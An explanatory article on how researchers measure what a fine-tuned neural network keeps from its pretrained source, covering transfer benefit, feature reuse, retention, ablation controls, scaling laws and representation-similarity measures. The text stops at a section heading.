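# How to tell what a fine-tuned neural network keeps from its pretrained source

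## Fine-tuning, and why accuracy does not show what was kept

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already been trained on other data. It is the standard way to adapt a large network to a specialised job, because few groups have the data or computing power to train one from scratch. A fine-tuned network therefore starts with whatever it learned in the earlier training. Researchers disagree about how much of that remains after fine-tuning and how much of it the network uses for its new task. The network's accuracy on the new task is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it does not answer either question.

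A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The final layer, or head, outputs a score for each possible answer. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with the right answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. ResNet-50, an image network common in studies of this subject, has about 23.6 million weights.

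A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle in an early layer or perhaps a wheel or a face in a late one. A layer's representation is the set of its activations over a collection of inputs, so 1,000 images and 500 units give a table of 1,000 rows and 500 columns. Weights and representations are not interchangeable. Reordering a layer's units and adjusting the next layer to match makes the weights look quite different, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

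*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) examined a recipe that had become routine in medical imaging. The experimenters first train a network to sort ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million everyday photographs, into 1,000 classes. This pretrained network is the source model. To produce the fine-tuned model, they replace the 1,000-way head with a five-way one and continue training on either photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic eye disease, or chest x-rays. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas a diseased retina may differ from a healthy one by a few small red dots, so it is not obvious how learning to tell dogs from lorries would help.

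Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million unlabelled photographs, in versions with between 385 and 22.1 million trainable parameters. Frozen weights keep their pretrained values, so the open question is what remains from pretraining in the weights that fine-tuning could change.

### Four things that "knowledge transfer" runs together

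People who say that knowledge transfers from one task to another may mean any of four things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Transfer benefit* is what a pretrained start gains over a random one: higher accuracy, faster training, or the same accuracy from less data. Measuring it takes another network, the scratch-trained model, which has the same design and the same target data but starts from random weights. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, express the gain as a fraction of the final performance:

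relative transfer performance = (A_fine-tuned − A_scratch) / A_fine-tuned

Here A is accuracy on the target task. Accuracies of 90% and 81% would give a value of 0.10, and equal accuracies would give zero, however high they are.

*Feature reuse* means that the fine-tuned model performs the target task with features the source model had learned. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) examined an ImageNet network fine-tuned on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. It compared the patterns generated to activate individual channels most strongly before and after fine-tuning. Some detectors of facial features in the middle layers had developed directly from ImageNet detectors. In the higher layers, the patterns before and after were rarely alike, which suggests that most face detectors there formed during fine-tuning.

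*Retention* is a weaker claim. It means that something present in the source model is still present in the fine-tuned model, whether or not that model uses it. *Common origin* is weaker still, and means only that two networks come from the same weights, however much those weights have since changed.

Reuse implies retention, since a network cannot use a feature it has lost, and retention implies common origin. Neither implication holds in reverse. A network can retain a feature without using it, and the standard evidence for this comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activations. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a line of experiments in which a network is trained on a new task and its outputs stop solving the old one, but a linear probe on its activations often still recovers the old answers. The activations still contain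 the information, but the outputs no longer use it for the old task.

A fine-tuned network can lose some of what its source model had learned. Raghu and colleagues fine-tuned a small network whose first layer had learned Gabor filters from ImageNet, which detect stripes of a given width and angle. Training on retinal photographs erased some of these filters, so the network could not reuse them, even though it still descended from its source model. Wrong outputs are weaker evidence of loss because, as the probes show, the knowledge may remain in the network. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a language model could give the correct identifier for 43 terms of a biological catalogue before fine-tuning, and during fine-tuning it began to give wrong identifiers for 24 of them. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a collapse on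 at least one benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task.

Similar features do not prove that one network was fine-tuned from another. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that many networks trained on natural images learn Gabor-like filters and blobs of colour in their first layer, across many datasets and tasks. Two unrelated networks can therefore share features that look inherited. This does not happen in every network, since the small network in the retinal study learned no Gabor filters when trained from scratch.

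Transfer benefit can occur without reuse, without retention of any feature and, strictly, without descent from the source weights. Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the pretrained layer. This initialization, which they named Mean Var, keeps only two numbers per layer and destroys every feature, but training from it still converged considerably faster than training from an ordinary random start.

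A network can also reuse pretrained features without becoming much more accurate. The same study found reuse in the lowest layers of ResNet-50 but almost no gain in accuracy, so any benefit from the reused features was mainly faster training. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained language models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. The models began to lose their skill at the artificial sequences as soon as training on text began. When the researchers instead mixed the sequences into every batch, the models kept the skill, but their prediction of ordinary text did not significantly improve. Starting from a source model can also make a network perform worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, describe this as negative transfer, a risk when the source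 task is very unlike the target.

### The case against accuracy

When a fine-tuned model beats its scratch-trained counterpart, the margin is a transfer benefit, but reused features are only one possible explanation for it. Another is the scale of the weights. Each layer of a deep network multiplies the output of the layer before, so over many layers, weights that are a little too large make activations grow uncontrollably, and weights that are a little too small make them fade. Pretrained weights are already at a workable scale. The Mean Var result shows a gain from this scale alone.

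Pretraining may also give the network a starting point that is easier to train from. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), vision transformers that were first trained briefly on procedurally generated data containing no images followed a different path through ImageNet training and reached higher accuracy than they did without it. No visual features can have carried over from that data, though something more abstract may have.

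A badly configured scratch-trained model also exaggerates the measured benefit of pretraining, because that benefit is the difference between two runs. Stern and colleagues reproduced a reported gain from pre-training on artificial data, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. They then changed only the scale of the initial embedding weights, the numbers that represent each word fragment. The model without the artificial data improved by 9.0%, and the difference between the two methods disappeared. With only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, however, a gain persisted even against the best-initialised baseline, provided the artificial data came as extra training.

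*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of network on five medical datasets. It concluded that weight statistics explain the small gains of convolutional networks on large datasets very different from ImageNet, but that feature reuse plays an important part in nearly all other cases. An investigator cannot tell from accuracy alone which explanation applies.

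Two models can be equally accurate without having learned the same thing. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) matched nine pairs of representations on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, so that average accuracy on the original task differed by only 0.0036. When they froze the networks and fitted new heads from a few labelled examples, performance on new tasks differed by 0.17. One member of each pair had trained with an added objective meant to preserve distinctions useful for such tasks, so the difference was deliberate, but accuracy on the original task did not reveal it.

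*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two tiny networks that draw the same picture of a skull by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary training. Because the picture is each network's entire output, the two agree on every input they have, yet their hidden units are organised in radically different ways. The example shows that even a complete test of outputs on ordinary inputs cannot determine how a network is organised internally, though it does not establish how often large networks diverge like this.

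Fine-tuned networks can also match the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and still differ from them in other ways. In the retinal study, ResNet-50 scored 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without, but the representations in the upper layers were clearly different. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found that both kinds of model were almost perfect on a set of letter images. Tiny adversarial changes to those images cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 2.90%, while the scratch-trained model still scored 99.92%.

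Kutlusan and Li give a recent medical example. When they used a full training set and tested on images from the same source, their adapted DINOv2 was no more accurate than networks trained from scratch. It led on all eight test sets from other sources, though one of these duplicates images from another. This lead may not be due to pretraining alone, because the scratch-trained networks had a different design, the convolutional U-Net, and used different image augmentation and optimiser settings. Any of these differences could account for part of the lead, so isolating the contribution of pretraining requires stricter comparisons.

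### The networks to compare

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) set out the comparison that much later work follows. It compares four networks of the same design: an untrained network with random weights, the source model, the fine-tuned model and the scratch-trained model. It also includes repeat runs, among them sibling models, which are two networks fine-tuned separately from the same source model.

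| Networks compared | What they have in common | What the comparison controls for or isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and source | Descent from the pretrained weights | Total change during fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned and scratch-trained | Design and target data | Effect of the pretrained start |
| Scratch-trained and its own untrained start | Initial random weights | How far training on the target data moves a network of this design |
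| Scratch-trained and source | Design only | Resemblance that arises without descent |
| Untrained and source | Design only | What the design yields before any learning |
| Two scratch-trained | Design and target data | Agreement that the target task produces by itself |
| Two siblings | Source weights, design and target data | Variation between fine-tuning runs; agreement due to the shared start, once set against two scratch-trained models |

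The third row is easy to leave out, but omitting it can lead to an overestimate of reuse. The lowest layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 is much like that of its source model, but Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layer of a large network also stays close to its starting point when that starting point is random. Part of the similarity therefore arises because the network is so large for its task that its early layers hardly need to change. Only similarity beyond that seen in the random case is evidence of reuse.

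Two models fine-tuned from the same source may agree because of that source or because of the target data, which would push any two networks the same way. The agreement between two models trained from scratch on the target data shows how much to expect from the data alone.

### Predicting transfer is a different problem

Researchers also study how to choose which of several source models to fine-tune. Fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of computation, so they rank the candidates by a transferability score, calculated from each model's features or predictions on the target data. LEEP, a well-known score, is the average log-likelihood of the target labels given the classes that the source model predicts. The H-score is high when the source model's features separate the target classes well and overlap little with one another. LogME measures the statistical evidence for the target labels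 given those features.

These scores have a mixed record as predictors. Sorkhei and colleagues tested 23 metrics in over 42,000 experiments and found that no existing metric was reliable across domains, tasks and network designs. Classifying target images by their nearest neighbours in the source model's features worked better. The established score that best predicted final accuracy was not the one that best predicted the gain over a random start. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, showed that a fixed ranking of networks, based mostly on size and not on the target data, beat every score they tried on the standard benchmark. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best-performing score.

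Even a perfect transferability score would not show what fine-tuning kept. A score computed from the source model and the target data has the same value whether fine-tuning then preserves every feature or erases them all. A measure of retention has to compare the fine-tuned model with its source. Timing alone does not distinguish the two kinds of measure, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, some transferability metrics are also computed during or after training.

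Several kinds of evidence can help show what a fine-tuned network kept from its source. Training experiments copy only some of the source model's layers, or only its weight statistics, before training on the target task, to test which part the benefit depends on. Similarity measures compare two layers' representations and, if the measures are trustworthy, show how much fine-tuning changed each layer. The distance between two networks' weights, and the error of networks whose weights lie between them, can indicate whether the two share an origin. Shared mistakes can also indicate this, and an investigator can collect them without access to the weights.

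The narrower question of whether one particular feature survived requires tools such as the crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned jointly on the activations of two networks. Finding a feature in both networks does not show that the fine-tuned model relies on it. Swapping layers between the source and the fine-tuned model comes closer to showing this, because it tests whether the parts still work together. Tests on inputs that no longer resemble the target task's data show whether the retained knowledge, including its weaknesses, still affects the network's behaviour.

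## Training experiments that remove part of what is transferred

An experimenter can find out which part of a source model produces the transfer benefit by transferring only some of it. The usual procedure is to copy certain weights into a new network, set the rest to random values, and train the network on the target task. If it performs as well as a network that received all the source weights, the copied weights were sufficient. If it does no better than a network trained from scratch, they contributed nothing on their own. Because the experimenter controls what each network receives, any difference in results beyond run-to-run variation is caused by what was transferred. The method takes a lot of compute because every comparison needs complete training runs.

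### Copying the first few layers

Yosinski and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2014. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each group. This kind of network slides small filters across an image to detect the same patterns everywhere. They then copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, set the remaining layers to random weights, and trained the new network to classify images from group B. They repeated this for every n from one to seven, once with the copied layers frozen and once with all layers free to change.

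Accuracy can fall with frozen layers for two reasons. Network A's features may be too specific to its own classes, or splitting the network may itself do damage. Neighbouring layers adjust to one another during training, and training new upper layers may not recover a combination that works with the old lower ones. Yosinski and colleagues called this fragile co-adaptation. To measure it separately, they copied the first n layers of network B, froze them, and retrained the layers above on group B. Because the copied layers had already been trained on group B, any loss must come from the split.

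| Layers copied and frozen | Loss when B's layers return to task B | Loss when A's layers move to task B | Main cause of the loss from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | None | Almost none | Neither |
| 1 to 3 | Some | Slight | The cut |
| 1 to 4, 1 to 5 | Largest | Larger | The cut |
| 1 to 6, 1 to 7 | Small | Larger | Features specific to A |

The losses in the middle of the network came mostly from the cut. Without the same-task control, the researchers would have attributed them to unsuitable features.

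Unsuitable features lowered accuracy more when the tasks were less alike. In a second experiment, one group contained 551 classes of man-made things and the other 449 classes of natural ones. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Features from the distant task still gave higher accuracy than frozen random filters, which brought accuracy close to chance once they filled three or more layers. Frozen random filters are a weak baseline, however, because training from scratch ordinarily updates every layer.

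More surprisingly, the networks whose copied layers could change ended up more accurate on B than the network trained only on B, by an average of 1.6% across all seven values of n and 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. A shortage of data does not explain the gain, since B had hundreds of thousands of images. Longer training does not explain it either, because networks that started from B's own layers and trained on B for the same total time showed no such improvement. The networks that started from A's layers beat them by 1.4%. Something from group A therefore still had an effect after 450,000 further training steps. The experiment does not show what it was, because copying a layer transfers both its features and the scale of its weights.

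### Keeping the scale and discarding the features

The Mean Var initialization keeps only the mean and variance of each pretrained layer's weights, to separate the effect of their scale from that of the learned features. Raghu and colleagues tested it on about 250,000 retinal photographs. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen eye that needs referral than to one that does not. On the full dataset, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUC by only 0.3 points, so there was little benefit to explain. Four smaller convolutional networks gained 0.1 points or nothing.

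With only 5,000 training images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. A simpler network about a third of its size scored 93.6% without pretraining and 93.9% with it. Switching to the smaller network without pretraining gave more than half of the gain, so much of the apparent value of pretraining came from using a network too large for the data.

The researchers also ran ResNet-50 from Mean Var on three larger subsets:

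| Training images | Random start | Mean Var | Full pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

At 10,000 images, weight statistics alone supplied 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained. At 100,000 the differences are too small to interpret.

To test which layers speed up training, Raghu and colleagues copied the pretrained weights up to a chosen depth, gave the layers above random weights, and counted the steps each network took to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the lowest layers saved the most steps, and the first layer saved more than any later addition. The researchers then replaced the first layer's filters with Gabor filters, which are stripe detectors generated from a formula, and these worked as well as the pretrained ones. The network therefore benefited from starting with such filters, whether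 or not they had been learned from photographs. The researchers could also give the upper layers random weights and half as many channels without losing speed or accuracy compared with full transfer.

### Scrambling the target images

Neyshabur and colleagues left the source model intact and changed the target task so that the model's features would no longer apply. They cut each target image into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. A block of 224 by 224 pixels is the whole image, so nothing changes. Shrinking the blocks breaks up objects first, then textures and edges, and at one pixel per block only the collection of colours remains. In the most extreme version, they moved each pixel's red, green and blue values separately. At each block size, they compared a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch on photographs, clip art and quick sketches.

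Both models became less accurate as the blocks shrank. The relative gain from pretraining also fell on photographs and clip art, but not on sketches. The fall is what one would expect if much of the gain came from reused visual features. Sketches look little like ImageNet photographs even before shuffling, so reused features may have contributed little to the gain on them.

By contrast, training speed, measured as average training accuracy over the first 100 passes through the data, stayed fairly stable for the fine-tuned models at all block sizes but fell sharply for the scratch-trained ones as the blocks shrank. Edge and texture detectors are not useful on images of shuffled pixels, so visual feature reuse cannot explain why the pretrained network still learned faster on them.

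Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics, meaning the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling preserves. Their experiment is good evidence that the benefit does not depend on visual features, but weaker evidence that low-level statistics cause it. The pretrained networks also kept the scale and arrangement of their weights, either of which could speed up training regardless of the pixel values. Adding a Mean Var network to the comparison would show how much scale contributes.

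### Dividing the gain between statistics and weights

Matsoukas and colleagues trained networks from ordinary random weights, from random weights with the same statistics as the pretrained ones, and from the full pretrained weights. They used five medical datasets and four designs of similar size, and ran each combination five times. The designs differ in how many assumptions about images are built in. ResNet-50 and Inception are convolutional, so they process nearby pixels together and apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image. DeiT-S, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and must learn which patches to relate almost entirely from data. Swin-T is also a transformer but restores some of the convolutional assumptions.

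The gain over a random start then divides into two parts:

full weights − random = (statistics − random) + (full weights − statistics)

For DeiT-S on ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions, the three starts gave recalls of 0.576, 0.607 and 0.824. Recall is the share of cases in a class that the network finds. Of the total gain of 0.248, statistics account for 0.031, and the remaining 0.217, about 87%, requires the weights themselves.

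The table gives the scores for the designs with the least and the most built-in knowledge, in the order random, statistics, full weights. The metric differs between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and number of images | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| APTOS 2019, retinal photographs, 3,662 | 0.684, 0.721, 0.894 | 0.845, 0.848, 0.888 |
| CBIS-DDSM, mammograms, 10,239 | 0.907, 0.895, 0.949 | 0.919, 0.933, 0.957 |
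| ISIC 2019, skin lesions, about 25,300 | 0.576, 0.607, 0.824 | 0.664, 0.635, 0.795 |
| CheXpert, chest x-rays, 224,316 | 0.740, 0.734, 0.792 | 0.796, 0.794, 0.800 |
| PatchCamelyon, tissue samples, 327,680 | 0.921, 0.916, 0.962 | 0.948, 0.959, 0.960 |

Unlike DeiT-S on ISIC, ResNet-50 on CheXpert gains hardly anything from pretraining, and its three scores lie within 0.006 of one another. Matsoukas and colleagues say that statistics largely explain the small benefits in cases like this. That fits the PatchCamelyon result, where statistics supply 0.011 of ResNet-50's gain of 0.012, but not the CheXpert result, where starting from statistics was slightly worse than starting from random weights.

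These results explain most of the apparent conflict between the earlier studies. Raghu and colleagues tested convolutional networks, mainly on two datasets with more than 200,000 images that look nothing like ImageNet. Under those conditions a network can learn what it needs from the target data, and pretraining adds little. Changing any one of the conditions can restore the gain. On CheXpert itself, DeiT-S, a transformer, gained 0.052 from pretraining and nothing from statistics. ResNet-50 gained 0.131 on ISIC, which is much smaller than CheXpert and, by the researchers' measure of distance between datasets, the closest of the five to ImageNet. Transfer also depends on the data outside medicine. In *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) found less transfer to larger and more diverse target datasets across twelve image collections.

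Two studies disagree about how much of the gain from pretraining comes from the statistics of the weights. Matsoukas and colleagues found that statistics supplied only 0.003 of ResNet-50's gain of 0.043 on the 3,662 retinal photographs of APTOS, while Raghu and colleagues found that they supplied nearly three-quarters of the gain on 10,000 retinal photographs. Both groups used ResNet-50 to grade the same disease, but their performance measures and image sizes differed. Tuning may also have contributed to the disagreement. Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and chose a higher one for random starts. Raghu and colleagues used fixed standard settings. If those settings suited random starts badly, better-scaled weights would have made a larger difference. Neither study tests this explanation.

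Matsoukas and colleagues also tested how the benefit depends on depth, using pretrained weights up to a certain block and only weight statistics above it. DeiT-S improved sharply once it inherited the first few blocks, and inheriting the first five worked about as well as inheriting all twelve. With pretrained weights, these early blocks attend both to each patch's neighbours and to distant parts of the image. Networks that started from statistics never learned to attend to neighbours, presumably because medical datasets are too small for them to learn it. ResNet-50 improved gradually with each inherited block on small datasets and hardly at all on large ones.

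The subtraction treats scale and features as separate contributions, but they may interact. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives exact results for diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which each input has its own chain of weights to the output. The initial scale of the weights places such a network in one of four regimes, which differ in how much fine-tuning can reuse old features and learn new ones. A smaller scale in the earlier layers allows both. If something similar holds in real networks, part of the effect of scale is to make features reusable, and subtraction cannot attribute that part to scale or features alone.

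### Controls on transformers and language models

*Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) later applied the statistics control to language models. The researchers pretrained models on artificial tasks, such as copying the input, and then kept only the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix. On two language tasks, these statistics recovered more than 70% of the benefit of the artificial pretraining. They recovered an average of 39% of the larger benefit of pretraining on natural text.

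A stricter control is to shuffle the weights within each layer, which keeps their values and destroys only their arrangement. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* applies this control to a small vision transformer first trained on sequences of balanced brackets. On CIFAR-100, the network reached 68.52% accuracy from a random start, 71.98% with the bracket-trained weights and 69.51% with those weights shuffled. The paper describes this as losing nearly all of the benefit, but the shuffled weights kept 0.99 of the 3.46 points gained, or 29%. That share is close to what weight statistics contribute in some of the medical comparisons, and it is too large to ignore when measuring feature reuse.

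This benefit came mostly from the later layers, unlike in the ImageNet experiments. The last four of the twelve blocks alone gave 71.66%, nearly the full benefit, while the first four gave only 68.91%. This is unsurprising, since brackets contain no edges or textures for early layers to learn. The early-layer pattern found with ImageNet therefore need not hold for source data other than photographs.

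A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on rule-generated sequences, then copied only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers into a new network and gave the other type random weights. One target task was to look up a value in a list of 30 labelled entries. Accuracy was 11.3% without any pretraining. It rose to 18.9% when everything was copied from a model trained to remove duplicates from a sequence, and to 88.9% when only that model's attention layers were copied.

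An experimenter who had tried only full transfer in this case would have concluded that the source model had little to offer, when in fact the inherited feed-forward layers were interfering with useful attention layers. Full transfer can also help when transferring one part alone hurts. For adding numbers with their digits reversed, full transfer from a model trained on a cellular automaton, a simple rule for updating a row of bits, raised accuracy from 76.4% without pretraining to 91.0%, while transferring only the feed-forward layers lowered it to 70.5%. A part that is insufficient alone may still be necessary in combination, so the effects of transferring each part separately do not add up to the effect of full transfer.

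Which layers helped most also depended on the target. When Jiang and colleagues trained the models on ordinary text, copying only the feed-forward layers worked best. Copying only the attention layers worked best for pure computer code, and full transfer worked best for code mixed with explanatory text. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports a similar test on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Copying only the attention layers kept most of the benefit, while copying only the feed-forward layers generally did not.

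The scale of the weights explained little of the benefit of pretraining in these small language models. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their scale, accuracy dropped dramatically. Adding random noise to the weights also lowered accuracy quickly. Pretraining had made the attention layers concentrate on few positions, so the researchers tested whether concentration alone explained the benefit by training fresh models with a penalty that encouraged it. These models did not gain the same benefit, which suggests that the particular positions mattered.

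### An arrangement that helps without shared features

If shuffling the weights destroys the benefit, the benefit depends on their arrangement, but this does not establish that the network was reusing features. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (Yu and Guth, 2026) shows this using tasks that seem to have no features in common.

In one experiment, researchers gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, trained a seven-layer convolutional network until it had memorised them all, and then trained it on a new set of random labels. Random labels leave nothing to generalise, so they measured only training speed, using the time at which training accuracy rose most steeply. After the first five or so passes through the old labels, each further pass saved about one pass on the new ones. This held approximately even when the two stages used different images. Pretraining on images of random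 pixels also helped, and for a while it saved more time than it took.

To locate the effect, Yu and Guth kept one type of weight at a time and reset the rest. Keeping only the final layer preserved much of the benefit, and so did keeping only the convolutional layers. The final layer's weights had grown to about 24 times their initial size. Shrinking them to their initial size without changing their arrangement removed the benefit, which means it came entirely from their scale. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and shrinking them made almost no difference, so the benefit of keeping them came from their arrangement.

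Part of the second benefit, faster training, came from the covariance of the convolutional weights, which describes how the weights feeding into a layer vary together. Yu and Guth kept the covariance, replaced the rest of each layer's structure with that of random weights, and realigned neighbouring layers so that their activations still matched. Some of the speed gain remained. When they instead replaced the covariance and kept the rest, the gain disappeared. Training can evidently arrange a network's weights in a way that makes later training easier, even on a task with unrelated answers.

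For this reason, if the subtraction is sound, feature reuse contributed at most the 87% of DeiT-S's gain that needs the actual weights. Some of that 87% may come from a generally helpful arrangement. Yu and Guth's evidence covers only training speed in one small network, so it does not show how large that portion is in other cases. There is also evidence that the content of the source task matters. Mohamud and Brink (2025) constructed pairs of tasks with controlled correlation and found that accuracy on the second task rose steadily with its correlation to the first, which a purely general benefit would not predict. Yet even when the tasks were provably uncorrelated, a network reusing pretrained layers did significantly better than chance, and reusing only the lower layers worked best.

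Another useful control would be a source model trained on the same images with random labels. It would share any general benefits of prior training but lack the features that come from learning real classes. An advantage of the ordinary source model over this control would therefore be better evidence of feature reuse than an advantage over a network initialized only with the source model's weight statistics.

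### Measuring the benefit in data or bits

A two-point gain in accuracy from pretraining may matter a great deal on one task and little on another, and the gain changes with the amount of target data. Some researchers therefore measure how much target data the pretraining is equivalent to. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models on Python code and recorded their loss, a measure of prediction error. They then found how much Python a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss when trained from scratch. The effective data transferred is that amount minus the fine-tuning data. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and its pretraining on English text was equivalent to about 300 million more characters, 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

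When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore has about 2.4 times as much effective data transferred. Ten times more fine-tuning data raises it only about 1.5 times, so pretraining adds less relative to the fine-tuning data as that data grows. Replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other languages left β unchanged, lowered α to 0.096 and raised k to 210,000. At 300,000 characters of Python, these values imply nearly four times as much transfer as pretraining on text alone.

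The effective data can also be negative. Small models with plenty of Python training data did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining on text. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if the pretrained weights could no longer adapt fully. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, and they suggest that better settings might remove the problem. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extends the approach to the amount of pretraining. It defines a transfer gap from the limit that a fitted formula approaches as pretraining increases indefinitely. The gap is meant to estimate the most that pretraining on one kind of data could contribute to another.

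Recent studies of artificial pretraining data measure its benefit by how much ordinary training data it replaces. Jiang and colleagues first trained a language model on 2.1 million rule-generated tokens, and it then matched the baseline loss on web text with 55% of the usual text. When the model kept only its feed-forward layers from that first stage, it needed 42%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, measure the benefit in bits. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit the labels of a set of images to a receiver who already has the images, and that both have identical copies of a network. For each image, the network assigns a probability to every label. The sender encodes the true label with a code based on these probabilities, which costs −log₂ p bits if the network gave that label probability p. A label with probability one-half costs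 one bit, and a label with probability one-eighth costs three. Both copies then train on the revealed label before moving to the next image. The total cost of k labels is

L(θ) = −Σ log₂ p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i), summed from i = 1 to k

where θ is the network's starting weights and p_(i−1) is its prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples. Information transfer is the number of bits that earlier training saves:

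L_IT = L(before training) − L(after training)

The k examples must not appear in the earlier training data, so memorised images do not count. With k = 1, the expected value is the drop in loss on new data. With thousands of examples, a network also scores higher if it learns the task quickly, even if its first predictions are no better than guesses.

That matters when two source models do best at different amounts of data. Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Before any further training, a network pretrained on a colour-distorted version of the same dataset classified 70.8% of images correctly, while one pretrained on ImageNet was at chance, 10.0%. After 10,000 examples, the ImageNet network was ahead, 91.8% to 84.6%. It also did better on the measure in bits, which covers the whole course of learning.

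The researchers also used information transfer to estimate what tasks have in common. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks, telling vehicles apart and telling animals apart, and compared how much information a network gained from each task when it learned that task alone and when it learned it after the other. By this estimate, about a quarter of the information for classifying animals was also useful for classifying vehicles. The method does not identify any feature that served both tasks.

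Effective data and information transfer are better units for measuring the benefit of transfer, but they don't measure what the network kept. Both depend on how well a network predicts as it learns, so well-scaled weights would raise both even if they contained no features.

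## How layer representations are compared, and how far the scores can be trusted

A more direct way to find out what a network kept is to give the fine-tuned model and its source model the same inputs and compare their activations layer by layer. This needs no further training of either network, but it reduces two large tables of numbers to a single score, and different ways of computing that score can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Transferred Discrepancy*, Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020) describe two studies that used different measures to compare networks trained from different random weights. One found that the networks learn completely different features, and the other found that they learn almost identical ones.

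### What a measure should ignore

Comparing neurons by position, neuron 1 with neuron 1 and so on, does not work for two networks trained separately, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Matching each neuron with the most similar one in the other network does not solve the problem either. One network might have a neuron for horizontal position and another for vertical position, while a second network has two neurons that each respond to a mix of both positions. No neuron then has an exact counterpart, although a rotation turns one pair of activations into the other.

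Neuron 12 of a fine-tuned model starts out as neuron 12 of the source model. A model trained from scratch has no such correspondence with either. A measure therefore can't rely on matching neurons by number if its scores are to be comparable across all three networks.

A similarity measure is invariant to a change if making the change never alters the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the main changes that a measure might need to ignore, including reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the activations, and multiplying all of them by the same number. The most permissive common measures also ignore every invertible linear transformation, which may stretch some directions and shrink others by any amount, as long as it can be undone.

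The argument for ignoring all invertible linear transformations when comparing layers is that the next layer can undo them, leaving the network's output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two arguments against ignoring them. One is that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, an invertible linear transformation can generally turn its activations into those of any other such layer. A measure that ignores these transformations then gives every such layer the same score, so it would be useless for comparing layers of 2,048 neurons on 1,000 images.

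Kornblith and colleagues also argued that it matters how much activations vary along each direction. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and these directions tend to be similar across networks trained from different random weights. They concluded that a measure should ignore rotations, reflections and overall scale, but not arbitrary stretching.

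### The main measures

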